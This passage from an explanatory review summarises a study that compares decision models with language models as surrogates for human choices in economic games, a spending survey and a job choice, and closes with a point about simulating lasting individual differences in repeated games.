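A newer remedy is to use decision models, which take a situation and a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. This makes them fast and cheap to run, and they give a distribution directly instead of one answer at a time. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models on a spending survey, a choice between jobs and five economic games.

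The games were the dictator, ultimatum, trust, public goods and bomb risk games, with seven roles between them. Saxena and colleagues divided the possible answers into ten ranges and averaged the results over the roles. They focused on the four decision models that scored highest on a general benchmark (Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and Perplexity's model), each with two answer formats. In 79 of 80 comparisons, these models were significantly closer to the human distribution than a language model was.

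But a guess that gave all ten ranges equal probability did almost as well. Perplexity's model did best but was only 2.4 percentage points closer to people's choices than that guess, and Jev was further away than the guess with both formats. The language models were about 8 to 18 points further away than the guess. Much of the decision models' advantage in games may therefore come from spreading their probabilities widely rather than from predicting which ranges people choose.

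A second measure supports this. Saxena and colleagues used a version of the Turing test from Mei and colleagues' study of ChatGPT. The test draws one answer from a model and one from a person, and the model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. Suppose 50% of people give half, 30% give nothing and 20% give a quarter. A model that always gives half wins 50% of the time, while a randomly chosen person beats another only 31% of the time. A model can therefore look more human than people do because its answers don't vary. On this test, every language model beat the four decision models in the games, by 5 to 29 percentage points.

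The decision models did better in the spending survey, where models answered as 1,000 American households about how they would respond to a 10% rise or fall in income. All four were closer than every language model to the human distribution, and they were about as good as the language models at giving typical answers. In the job choice, the share of people who preferred a flexible job changed gradually with the difference in pay. The decision models reproduced this, while the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. Outside the games, decision models thus restored variety with fewer drawbacks. The comparison between strategic and other tasks is imperfect because the survey prompts described each household while the game prompts described no one, and because the dictator and bomb risk games do not require a belief about another player's choice.

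The form of the answer may explain part of the improvement. GPT-6 Luna was tested both as a language model that wrote its answers and as a decision model that returned probabilities. In the spending survey, its written answers diverged from people's by about 1.6, compared with 0.66 for a guess that treats every option as equally likely. The probabilities it returned as a decision model diverged less than that guess. This agrees with BehaviorBench, where most models described people's choices better than they reproduced them. A fairer comparison in the games would also collect probabilities from the language models.

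Saxena and colleagues did not train the decision models on human choices from these games, but the models were released after the experiments had been published, so their training data may have included the results. The researchers also measured only how well the models matched the behaviour of groups, not whether they predicted individuals' choices.

In repeated games, a simulation needs to reproduce lasting differences between people as well as the distribution of choices in each round. If the five people in the effort game keep choosing 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the minimum is 1 in every round, and the others can learn who keeps choosing it. If a simulation instead draws each player's effort at random from those five numbers every round, the minimum is 1 in only 67% of rounds, and a different player may be responsible each time. Manning and Horton's method could avoid this, because each simulated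 player keeps one instruction, but all their games lasted a single round.
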